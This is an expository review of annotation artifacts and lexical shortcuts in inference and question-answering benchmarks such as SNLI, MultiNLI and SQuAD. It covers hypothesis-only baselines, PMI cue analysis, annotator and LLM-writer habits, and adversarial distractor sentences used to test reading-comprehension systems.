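# Annotation artifacts and lexical shortcuts in question-answering and inference benchmarks

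## What annotation artifacts are and how these benchmarks are made

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset's items that results from how the dataset was made and gives away the right answer. The datasets discussed here are benchmarks, fixed collections of items that researchers use to test whether a language model can read a passage, draw an inference or recall a fact. When the wording of an item gives away the answer, a model can score well without doing any of these things.

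A single case makes this concrete. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Paid online workers read a photo caption, the premise, and wrote three further sentences about it, the hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", SNLI has these:

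| Label | Hypothesis | Giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (true) | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | "at least", and "people" for a woman and two men |
| Neutral (possible) | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | the added purpose, "to help provide for her family" |
| Contradiction (false) | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | "not" |

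Someone who has read a few hundred other SNLI items could probably label all three without seeing the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used this example in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* to illustrate how SNLI's writers worked. The writers made true statements by making a number or a person's sex less specific, uncertain ones by adding a purpose, and false ones by adding a negation. A simple word-based classifier using only the hypotheses labelled 67% of the test items correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. The labels in the table are all correct, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any single item incorrect. The problem is that negation appears far too often in the contradictions across the dataset as a whole.

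### Task formats and baselines

In natural language inference (NLI), the task is to decide whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). "True" is meant in the everyday sense, not the strictly logical one, since SNLI's instructions told workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. The labels also need a convention for whether the two sentences refer to the same thing. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem in SNLI by having both sentences describe one photograph. Some other inference datasets have only two labels, entailed and not entailed.

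Question-answering benchmarks come in several formats. In extractive question answering, the model gets a passage and a question, and the answer is a verbatim span of the passage. A yes/no question with a passage is close to inference, with the passage as premise and the question as hypothesis. BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence snippets from the literature, contains many such questions. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice item as a question stem and a set of choices, one of which is the best answer and the rest distractors. A cue in such an item is usually in the wording of the choices.

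Many benchmarks have a training set of labeled items, from which a model learns, and a test set of different items, on which researchers score it. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. Each photo caption used as a premise appears in only one of these sets, so a model can't benefit from having seen a test premise in training. But about 2,500 workers wrote the hypotheses under one set of instructions, so a habit such as writing "not" into contradictions can appear in both the training and test sets.

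A model's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the majority-class baseline, which is the score from always giving the most frequent label. This baseline is 34.3% for SNLI, because each worker wrote one hypothesis per label and the labels are therefore almost evenly balanced. When Bowman and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "not entailed" to run some older systems, the baseline rose to 66%. It is 85% on the test set of Add-one RTE, a small inference dataset about adjectives. An accuracy of 70% is therefore about twice the baseline on three-label SNLI but below the baseline on Add-one RTE.

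### Four ways of producing items

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) sorted ten inference datasets by whether people wrote the hypotheses, people judged existing pairs, or software converted data from other tasks. They count filling in templates as conversion, but it is better treated separately because it leaves its own cues.

The people who wrote SNLI's sentences knew the label before writing each one. Their instructions gave one example, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with a suggested sentence for each label: animals outdoors (true), puppies running to catch a stick (possible), and pets sitting on a couch (false). SNLI's successor, MultiNLI (also MNLI), extended the method to premises from fiction, letters and telephone speech. Much multiple-choice data is made in a similar way, since someone has to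 write wrong answers on purpose. Crowd workers wrote five of the twelve benchmarks in the *BenchMarker* audit, and another four came from student exams. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) point out in *Artifacts or Abduction* that in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so style alone may separate them.

Some benchmarks are made by pairing sentences automatically and then having people label the pairs. To build SciTail, researchers turned science questions and their answers into statements, used software to pair each statement with sentences from science texts, and had crowd workers label the pairs. Nobody writes a sentence to fit a label under this method, but some cues remain. The hypothesis-only classifier of Poliak and colleagues scored 66.6% on SciTail, against a majority-class baseline of 60.0%. It only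 matched the baseline on SICK, which was made by using rules to rewrite existing sentences. That result does not show that SICK is free of artifacts, because Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that negation and word overlap predict its labels, and a classifier that sees no premise cannot measure overlap.

Some inference benchmarks are converted from other datasets. One began as a test of pronouns. Software replaced the pronoun in sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient" with the right referent to make true hypotheses ("People raise dogs because dogs are obedient") and with the wrong one to make false hypotheses. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 50%, no better than chance, even though a person could judge these hypotheses without the premise. The score depends on the model used as the classifier, and one with more world knowledge would presumably do better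 without relying on any cue.

Some benchmark items are made from templates, which are fixed question forms with slots that software fills from existing data. This can produce thousands of items, and makers of clinical question sets do it with patient records. When the wording around the slots never changes, any slot value that usually goes with one answer becomes a cue to that answer. On a set of 150,000 templated premise-hypothesis pairs, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", a classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 86.6%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 65.4%, and the best published system, which also saw the premises, had scored 80.6%. Skewed source data also creates cues in newer benchmarks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the answers to the counting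 questions in VSI-Bench, a templated set of spatial questions about videos, are "2".

Across the ten datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier improved most over the baseline on those where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues found no other clear trend by construction method. The templated dataset shows why, because it still has regularities even without a human writer.

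### Cues, artifacts and shortcuts

A cue is a surface feature of an item, such as a word or its length, that predicts the label. For a word *w* and a label *l*, Poliak and colleagues measure this as

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label. Suppose "not" occurred 300 times in a set of hypotheses, 210 of them in contradictions. Then p would be 0.7, where a word that predicts nothing would have about 0.33 in a three-label set with equal numbers. Equal numbers of items per label do nothing to prevent this, and SNLI's labels are balanced by design.

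An annotation artifact is a cue that comes from how the dataset was made rather than from the task itself. The two sources are not always easy to separate. A dog is an animal, so a model that links "animal" with entailment has learned something true about the language as well as something about SNLI's writers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) find the same difficulty with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Negation is the strongest cue to its correct answers, but the correct reply to a misconception is often a denial. They still argue that the wording of answers in a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much about which ones are correct.

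A shortcut is a rule a model uses to reach the right answer through cues in the data, skipping the reasoning the item is meant to test. Finding a cue does not show that any particular model follows it. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) use the older name from animal research, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

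Researchers usually look for cues with a partial-input baseline, a model that gets only part of each item. For inference, this is the hypothesis-only baseline. For multiple choice, the equivalent measure is choices-only accuracy, the score without the question. A high score shows that the missing part was not needed, but it does not show why. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested five language models on BioASQ's yes/no questions with the evidence removed. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). Without the evidence, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance AUC. Yet a classifier trained on the words of the questions got 64.5% of recent test items right, slightly below the majority-class baseline of 64.9%. The questions held almost no word cues, and the most likely explanation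 is that the models already knew the biomedicine.

Other faults can distort a score too, and they call for different repairs:

- **Contamination** means that a model has seen the test items in training. Balepur and colleagues detected 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. A contaminated item may contain no cue at all, and a brand-new item may be full of them.
- **Wrong labels** are errors in the answer key. When four more workers checked a sample of SNLI, the majority overruled the writer's label in 6.8% of pairs and reached no verdict in 2%.
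- **Preference for a position** is a model's leaning towards, say, option A whatever it contains. Shuffling the options exposes it, whereas a cue in the wording moves along with its option. Models can lean towards a label in the same way. With the nouns deleted, one model that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested gave a single answer to at least 96% of the items in three datasets.

### Two routes from a cue to a higher score

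A model trained on a dataset learns that dataset's cues from the labelled examples. The classifier that scored 67% on SNLI learned the cue "not" this way, from half a million training pairs. A general language model may never have trained on the benchmark, but it applies patterns learned from other tests and texts, for instance that a sentence with a flat denial tends to be the false one.

Testing a model with and without training on a benchmark's data helps separate patterns it learns from that data from what it already knew. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) did this for Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Without such training, the models of the day were at chance under strict scoring, and the paper attributes most of the apparent progress to the training. Brown and colleagues later applied the idea to visual benchmarks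 with the images and videos withheld. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B, a small 2024 model, scored 24.7 without training on the benchmark. It scored 42.7 when trained on the text of four fifths of the test set and tested on the remaining fifth, with each fifth held out in turn, so the benchmark's weakness was patterns that a model could learn from the set itself. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, the same training changed almost nothing, but GPT-4o, also from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the pictures, so the weakness there was mostly what models already knew.

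A November 2026 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether general models also follow the cues of inference data on items they cannot have seen before. The researchers took sentences from new Wikipedia pages and had two language models write hypotheses for them, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When they deleted every noun, all eight models tested kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they instead left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested that way kept more of it on the cue-free items. Most items had only one volunteer labeller, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was the same every time. With nothing deleted, the models got 93–98% of the cue-free items right, so they could draw the inference without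 the cues but still relied on them when words were missing.

One model can also combine these routes. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a cue based on how common the hypothesis's words are compared with the premise's. General models already relied on this cue, and models trained further on inference data did poorly on examples where the pattern was reversed.

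### An early case: the Story Cloze task

Researchers had found artifacts in a common-sense benchmark well before the SNLI result. In the ROC Story Cloze task of 2016, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks the right one of two endings. The same worker wrote both endings to each story so that personal style could not distinguish them, and nine baselines scored near chance. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) then trained a simple classifier on the endings alone, using their length and short runs of words and letters. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best system then available. A neural model by Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), also without the stories, got 72.5%. Wrong endings used fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", while right ones tended to use more exclamation marks. Because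 the same person had written both endings, Schwartz and colleagues attributed the difference to the instructions, concluding that people write differently when told to write something wrong. Language models also leave such cues when they write inference hypotheses to order. According to *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the capitalised word "There" signals entailment in their hypotheses, a cue absent from the hypotheses that people wrote for SNLI.

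## How writing a sentence to fit a label leaves cues

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote SNLI's hypotheses. They saw a photo's caption but not the photo, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length and accepted bare noun phrases instead of full sentences. They warned workers on the help page not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. The hypotheses averaged about 8 words, compared with 14 for the captions. For the later clinical dataset MedNLI, physicians also wrote one sentence per label.

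An annotator can use a simple trick to write a sentence for each label. Suppose the caption is "A man in a red jacket is playing guitar on the beach" (an invented example). A sentence that is definitely true can't add anything the caption leaves open, so it is safest to give less detail, as in "A person is playing an instrument outdoors." A sentence that might be true has to add something, such as a motive, as in "A man is playing guitar to impress his friends." A false sentence has to contradict the caption, as "Nobody is playing guitar" and "The man is sleeping" both do. These answers are all correct and take seconds to write, and the same tricks work on the next caption.

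Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the artifacts arose because workers adopted rules of thumb to write quickly. Poliak and colleagues add that the task neither guided workers to write less obvious sentences nor rewarded them for doing so. Both groups inferred these explanations from the finished sentences rather than from watching people write.

### The cues for each label

| Label | Cheap way to write it | Words that became cues in SNLI |
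|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Say less than the caption does | animal, instrument, outdoors, at least, person |
| Neutral | Add a detail, a ranking or a motive | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Deny the scene or replace it with an incompatible one | nobody, no, sleeping, naked, cat |

Some of these words are cues only because of what the photographs show. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity and "naked" contradicts any description of clothing, so both are useful for contradicting captions of people doing things. "Cat" is probably common in contradictions because the photo collection has many dogs. Of the ten frequent contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list for SNLI, three are about sleep and four ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty") indicate that people or things are absent.

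Phrases can be stronger cues than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. In SNLI, 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "tall human" are neutral, and 94.2% of those containing "in [any word] bed" are contradictions. So are 85.2% of those containing "video games", though the phrase does not make a hypothesis false by itself. "Nobody is" appears only in contradictions, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025).

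Length is also a cue, because removing information shortens a sentence and adding a motive lengthens it. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

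The example about two dogs in SNLI's instructions contains several of the same cues. Its true sentence, "There are animals outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs and uses two words that later became entailment cues. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Its false sentence mentions a couch. In a large sample of SNLI's training data, 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. SNLI alone can't show whether it did, because all workers saw the same example and "outdoors" is also a natural word for describing photographs.

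### Pointwise mutual information

To rank the cue words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class)) ]

"Class" here means the label. The fraction inside the logarithm equals p(class | word) / p(class). This is the label's share of the hypotheses containing the word, divided by its share of the whole dataset.

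Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of examples for each of its three labels, and a word occurs in 100 hypotheses, 80 of them contradictions. Contradictions make up 0.8 of those hypotheses and one third of the dataset, a ratio of 2.4. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, about 1.26 bits. A word unrelated to the label has a ratio of 1 and a PMI of 0. A word that occurs only in contradictions has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of about 1.58 bits, the highest possible value in this dataset.

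This measure can overrate rare words. A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, gets a PMI of 1.58 bits, though the pattern may be due to chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. In the invented case, counts of 80, 10 and 10 become 180, 110 and 110, and the PMI falls to 0.43 bits. The PMI of the word seen twice falls to 0.02 bits. A word with the same 80% share but 10,000 occurrences would still have a PMI of 1.24 bits. The adjusted ranking therefore puts words higher when they are both common and concentrated in one label, and a classifier can use these words most often.

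Even the words most strongly linked to a label are fairly uncommon. In SNLI, each of the top five contradiction words appears in 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions; in MultiNLI, the range is 0.1% to 7.6%. A classifier gets its accuracy by adding up many such cues, so deleting a few of these words would leave most of the problem in place. Liu and colleagues reached 60.2% accuracy on SNLI with a classifier that used only single words linked to labels, and 64.4% with multi-word patterns.

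The text classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on whole hypotheses scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on test items from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on items from other genres. The majority-class baseline is about 35% for both MultiNLI test sets. The small difference between the two MultiNLI scores suggests that most of the dataset's cues come from the writing task rather than from a topic.

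MultiNLI's lower score may reflect its wider range of premises, since "outdoors" and "sleeping" are of little use in writing a hypothesis about a letter or a government report. The patterns found by Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Negation can contradict a premise on any subject, and MultiNLI's strongest contradiction patterns, such as "there are no", are still right about 90% of the time. Its strongest entailment patterns are right only about 70% of the time.

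Stronger classifiers find more cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on SNLI hypotheses alone. It reached 72% accuracy with about a quarter of the data. The 67% is therefore a lower limit on how accurately labels can be predicted from the hypotheses.

### Easy and hard items

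A model given both the premise and the hypothesis might still not use the cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the full training data, including premises, and scored them on each part.

The strongest of the three models, DIIN, got 86.5% of SNLI's test items right overall, 93.4% of the easy ones and 72.7% of the hard ones. About two thirds of the items are easy, so the overall score mostly reflects them. On MultiNLI, DIIN scored 77.0% overall and 64.1% on hard items. The other two models' scores dropped similarly on hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the models' ability to draw inferences had been overestimated.

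The drop could also have other causes, because choosing items that go against the usual pattern may collect a disproportionate share of labelling errors, along with items that are simply difficult. In a hard item from Liu and colleagues, who used their patterns to build a stricter hard set, the premise describes a bare-chested man pushing his head and arm through a toilet seat, and the hypothesis calls him "a gentleman with no chest hair". The label is entailment, although the word "no" points to contradiction. That label is doubtful, since a bare chest can have hair on it.

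"Hard" means only that one particular classifier failed on an item without the premise, so hard items can also contain cues. Removing all contradictions that contain "no", for example, leaves the word only in entailments and neutral items, which makes it evidence against contradiction. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that a simple measure of word overlap between premise and hypothesis did better on SNLI's hard items than on the others. Models may therefore have a different shortcut on the hard items.

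Later models narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues found that BERT scored 90.5% on SNLI overall and 80.3% on the original hard items, while RoBERTa, a 2019 successor, scored 91.7% and 82.7%. RoBERTa's drop was 9 points, compared with nearly 14 for DIIN. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MultiNLI in a similar way and tested OLMo 3 32B, a general language model that they had not trained on the task. It got 93.6% of the easy items and 87.4% of the hard ones right, a gap of about 6 points. DIIN's scores on its own easy and hard parts of MultiNLI had been 23 points apart. The old results are still good evidence about the datasets, but they no longer show what models can do, because current models can answer most hard items.

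### Ten datasets compared

If writing sentences to fit a label causes the cues, datasets made in other ways should have fewer of them. The table shows how the hypothesis-only classifier of Poliak and colleagues scored on all ten of their datasets, from largest to smallest. Scores are percentages on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, which uses the development set.

| Dataset | Items | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Majority class | Gain in points |
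|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | People writing to a label | 69.0 | 34.3 | 35 |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | People writing to a label | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Templates | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Software replacing one word of the premise | 61.1 | 57.5 | 4 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Software, with people rating likelihood | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 | 7 |
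| SICK | 10,000 | Rules rewriting existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | 10,000 | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Add-one RTE | 5,000 | Adding or removing an adjective | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
| DPR | 3,400 | Software replacing a pronoun | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The classifier doubled the baseline on SNLI, by far its largest gain. But it gained slightly more points on SPR's templated hypotheses than on MultiNLI.

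The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest. On them, the classifier did no better than giving every item the most common label. This could be because the items contain no cues or because there are too few examples to learn the cues from. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence that rewriting captions or replacing pronouns produces items without cues.

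MPE provides better evidence. Its hypotheses are simplified captions from the same photograph collection that SNLI used, but no one wrote them to be true or false. In SNLI, 88% of the hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions. In MPE, the most frequent word on the contradiction list is "sitting", and only 51% of the hypotheses with that word are contradictions. Because the subject matter is nearly the same, the difference suggests that the writing task caused SNLI's stronger cues.

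The gains on SPR and FN+ have other causes. SPR hypotheses describe the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). A classifier can get these right by learning which nouns refer to people. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call this an error, since it is knowledge about the world, but such items don't test whether a model used the premise.

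Using software instead of human writers can replace one kind of cue with another. In FN+, the cue is bad grammar. Software made the not-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with something that wasn't a paraphrase, which could turn "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand and found that 88% of those the classifier correctly labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled not entailed.

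### Each writer's habits

Individual workers also have habits, which matter more when a few people write most of a dataset. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets that record who wrote each item. MultiNLI had 380 writers for about 400,000 items. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, had 84 writers for about 5,500 items, and one person wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, had 132 writers for about 11,000 items.

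When BERT was retrained with the writer's identity added to each item, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was small enough to be chance. BERT could also often identify an item's writer from the text alone. When it had to recognize the five most productive writers, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

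They then tested BERT on items by writers whose work it had not seen in training. For OpenBookQA, they set aside five groups of five occasional writers. For every group, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

Models might score lower on a new writer's items because those items are harder. To test this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers and moved 10% to 30% of a writer's items into the training set, keeping its size constant. This should help little if the items are difficult in themselves. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MultiNLI. The low scores on the first two datasets were therefore mostly due to the models not having trained on those writers' items.

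Given these results, personal style is probably not the main source of the cues in MultiNLI, which had many writers whom BERT had trouble telling apart. SNLI had even more writers, so its cues are more likely to be habits that most people fall into when asked to write a sentence for each of the same three labels. The Story Cloze writers also fell into shared habits when writing wrong endings.

### Patterns set by the instructions

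Workers also imitate the examples in their instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, collected the instructions for 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering, and looked for the most common word pattern in each benchmark's examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples followed that pattern, as did about 60% of the items workers then wrote.

Workers sometimes used a pattern more often than it appeared in the examples they were given. For Quoref, a dataset about tracking who or what a passage refers to, 36% of the examples asked for someone's or something's name, compared with nearly 60% of the finished questions. The instructions for another benchmark, MC-TACO, gave three examples of questions about how long events last, all beginning with "how long", and 87.6% of the finished questions of that type have the same form.

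Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples in the instructions lead people to write "how long", or whether people simply ask about duration that way. They had ten graduate students in the field write questions from the instructions with and without the examples. With the examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. For Quoref the shares were 32% and 8%. The experiment is small, but it changes only the examples, which was not possible with SNLI's data. Part of the pattern is natural, since participants often used "how long" even without the examples.

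When many questions repeat a pattern such as "how long", the benchmark tests a narrower skill than its name suggests. The pattern is not strictly a cue, because it does not reveal the answer. When Parmar and colleagues trained T5-base, a mid-sized model of the time, only on questions that followed the pattern, it averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. (These averages include one dataset on which they used a different model.) Training on all questions reduced the difference to 4 points, and a larger version of T5 showed a smaller difference with either training set.

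SNLI's instructions carried a greater risk because they gave one example sentence for each label. A worker who imitates the style of "There are animals outdoors" does so only when writing entailments, so the pattern becomes a cue for that label. The experiment by Parmar and colleagues makes the suspected priming in SNLI more plausible, though they did not study inference data. They recommend showing each worker a different, varied set of examples.

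### Items written by language models

Language models now write many datasets, without human fatigue or haste. To test whether this leaves fewer cues in the items, Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to four models from 2023 and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They kept GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and dropped the fourth model because too many of its labels were wrong.

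Hypothesis-only classifiers did better on the new data than on the original:

| Writer | BERT, hypothesis only | Simple word-count classifier, hypothesis only | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 64% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 80% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 91% | 85% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 92% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's dataset would have ranked best of the four on label quality alone. In a hand check of 300 items per dataset, its labels were slightly more accurate than those of SNLI's workers. But the sentences GPT-4 wrote contained cues that revealed nearly every answer.

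The models wrote to fit labels in the same ways people did, but far more uniformly. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth, contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". When the premise described two women hiking in the wilderness, the SNLI worker's contradiction put them in a living room, and GPT-4's had them swimming in a pool. All 4,092 occurrences of "Someone" in Llama 2's hypotheses are in neutral ones. Using only ten words, the word-count classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

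Hypotheses written by GPT-4 also contain cues found in those written by people. BERT trained on the hypotheses of SNLI's workers scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's. When trained on GPT-4's hypotheses, it scored 65% on SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to use a narrower set of these cues than people do.

Several of the giveaway words, including "There", "outdoors", "catch" and "couch", come from the example in the instructions, which the prompt repeated to show the output format. Another likely cause is that the models handled each caption separately. A human worker could read the help page's warning and remember having used a sentence before, but GPT-4 had no record of the thousands of times it had already written about a pool. Using one model to write a whole dataset also resembles the extreme case of relying on one very productive worker. In a longer version of the study, *Biases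 in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak note that they used a single prompt and that small changes in wording can alter a model's output considerably. Their results therefore apply only to unfiltered text from one prompt.

More recent language models still leave cues when they follow the old instructions. In the 2026 experiment by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote new items from MultiNLI's instructions and sample items. The researchers then tested a hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MultiNLI's human-written data from 2018, on these items. The cues it had learned from people's sentences helped predict which new items would be less affected by deleting nouns. The deletion reduced the accuracy of all eight tested models by 11 to 28 points less on the items the classifier got right than on the rest, and for seven of the eight this difference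 was larger than chance would readily explain.

Instructions to avoid cues help only with the cues they mention. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write inference items about Southeast Asian culture. Their prompt banned contradictions made by adding "not", hedges such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and words such as "all" and "only" outside entailments. It also required hypotheses for the same premise to differ in length by at most four words. In a pilot, frequent words were still linked to particular labels, so the researchers banned those words too.

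They then kept only the items that two classifiers both got wrong, one based on word counts and the other a strong inference model. In the first round, 492 of 23,712 items (about 2%) passed. The pass rate is a poor measure of how many items contained cues, because both classifiers saw the premise and the inference model could have answered many items by sound reasoning.

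## Matching words between question and passage instead of reading

A partial-input baseline sees only one part of each item, so it can find cues within that part but misses shortcuts that depend on comparing parts. In question answering, a model can pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take its answer from there. In inference, a model can label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all of its words occur in the premise.

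The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Both hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, so the overlap rule labels both as entailed and gets the second one wrong. A hypothesis-only baseline would not reveal this shortcut, because the two hypotheses are equally plausible when read alone.

A model can answer some questions by finding the sentence in the passage that shares words with the question. One question about an American football article asks for "the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII". Only one sentence in the paragraph mentions both 38 and Super Bowl XXXIII, and the only person it names is John Elway, the correct answer. A model can find him without working out how old anyone was. The same method works on many questions in emrQA, a set of questions about patient records, because they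 share key phrases with the evidence.

### Scores without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran partial-input tests on five reading comprehension benchmarks. They either paired passages with random questions or replaced the passages with random words mixed with the candidate answers. The best-known of the five, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a span of the paragraph. SQuAD scores are in F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one (100 is perfect). The other scores in the table are percentages of correct answers.

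| Benchmark | What the model must find | Full item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A span that answers the question | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | The name missing from a news summary | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | The person missing from a news sentence | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | The name missing from a story's next sentence | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
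| Children's Book Test, common nouns | The noun missing from a story's next sentence | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |

The Children's Book Test gives ten candidates per question, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that wasn't given the story got about half of the missing names and nouns right. When the missing word was a verb or preposition, a weaker model did slightly better without the story than with it. The bAbI benchmark consists of 20 small tasks generated from templates. Models given only the passage scored at least 50% on 14 of them. On one task, they scored 60%, while the model given both the passage and the question scored 39%.

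Kaushik and Lipton concluded that SQuAD was designed with unusual care. Its question-only score supports this only weakly, since hardly any model could pick the right span out of random words. The passage-only score of 14.8 is better evidence that SQuAD's answers depend on the question. But a model can use the question just by looking for the question's words in the passage.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

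A year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had tested SQuAD systems for this weakness. They added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question without answering it, so the correct answer stayed the same. Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps:

1. Software changes the question's meaning by swapping some words for antonyms and replacing names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
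2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent then tries every remaining version on the system under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

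Average F1 across sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most robust system scored 46.6. When Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen approved sentence instead of the most damaging one, the systems averaged about 47, while people's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2. In the football example, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and one of the stronger systems changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

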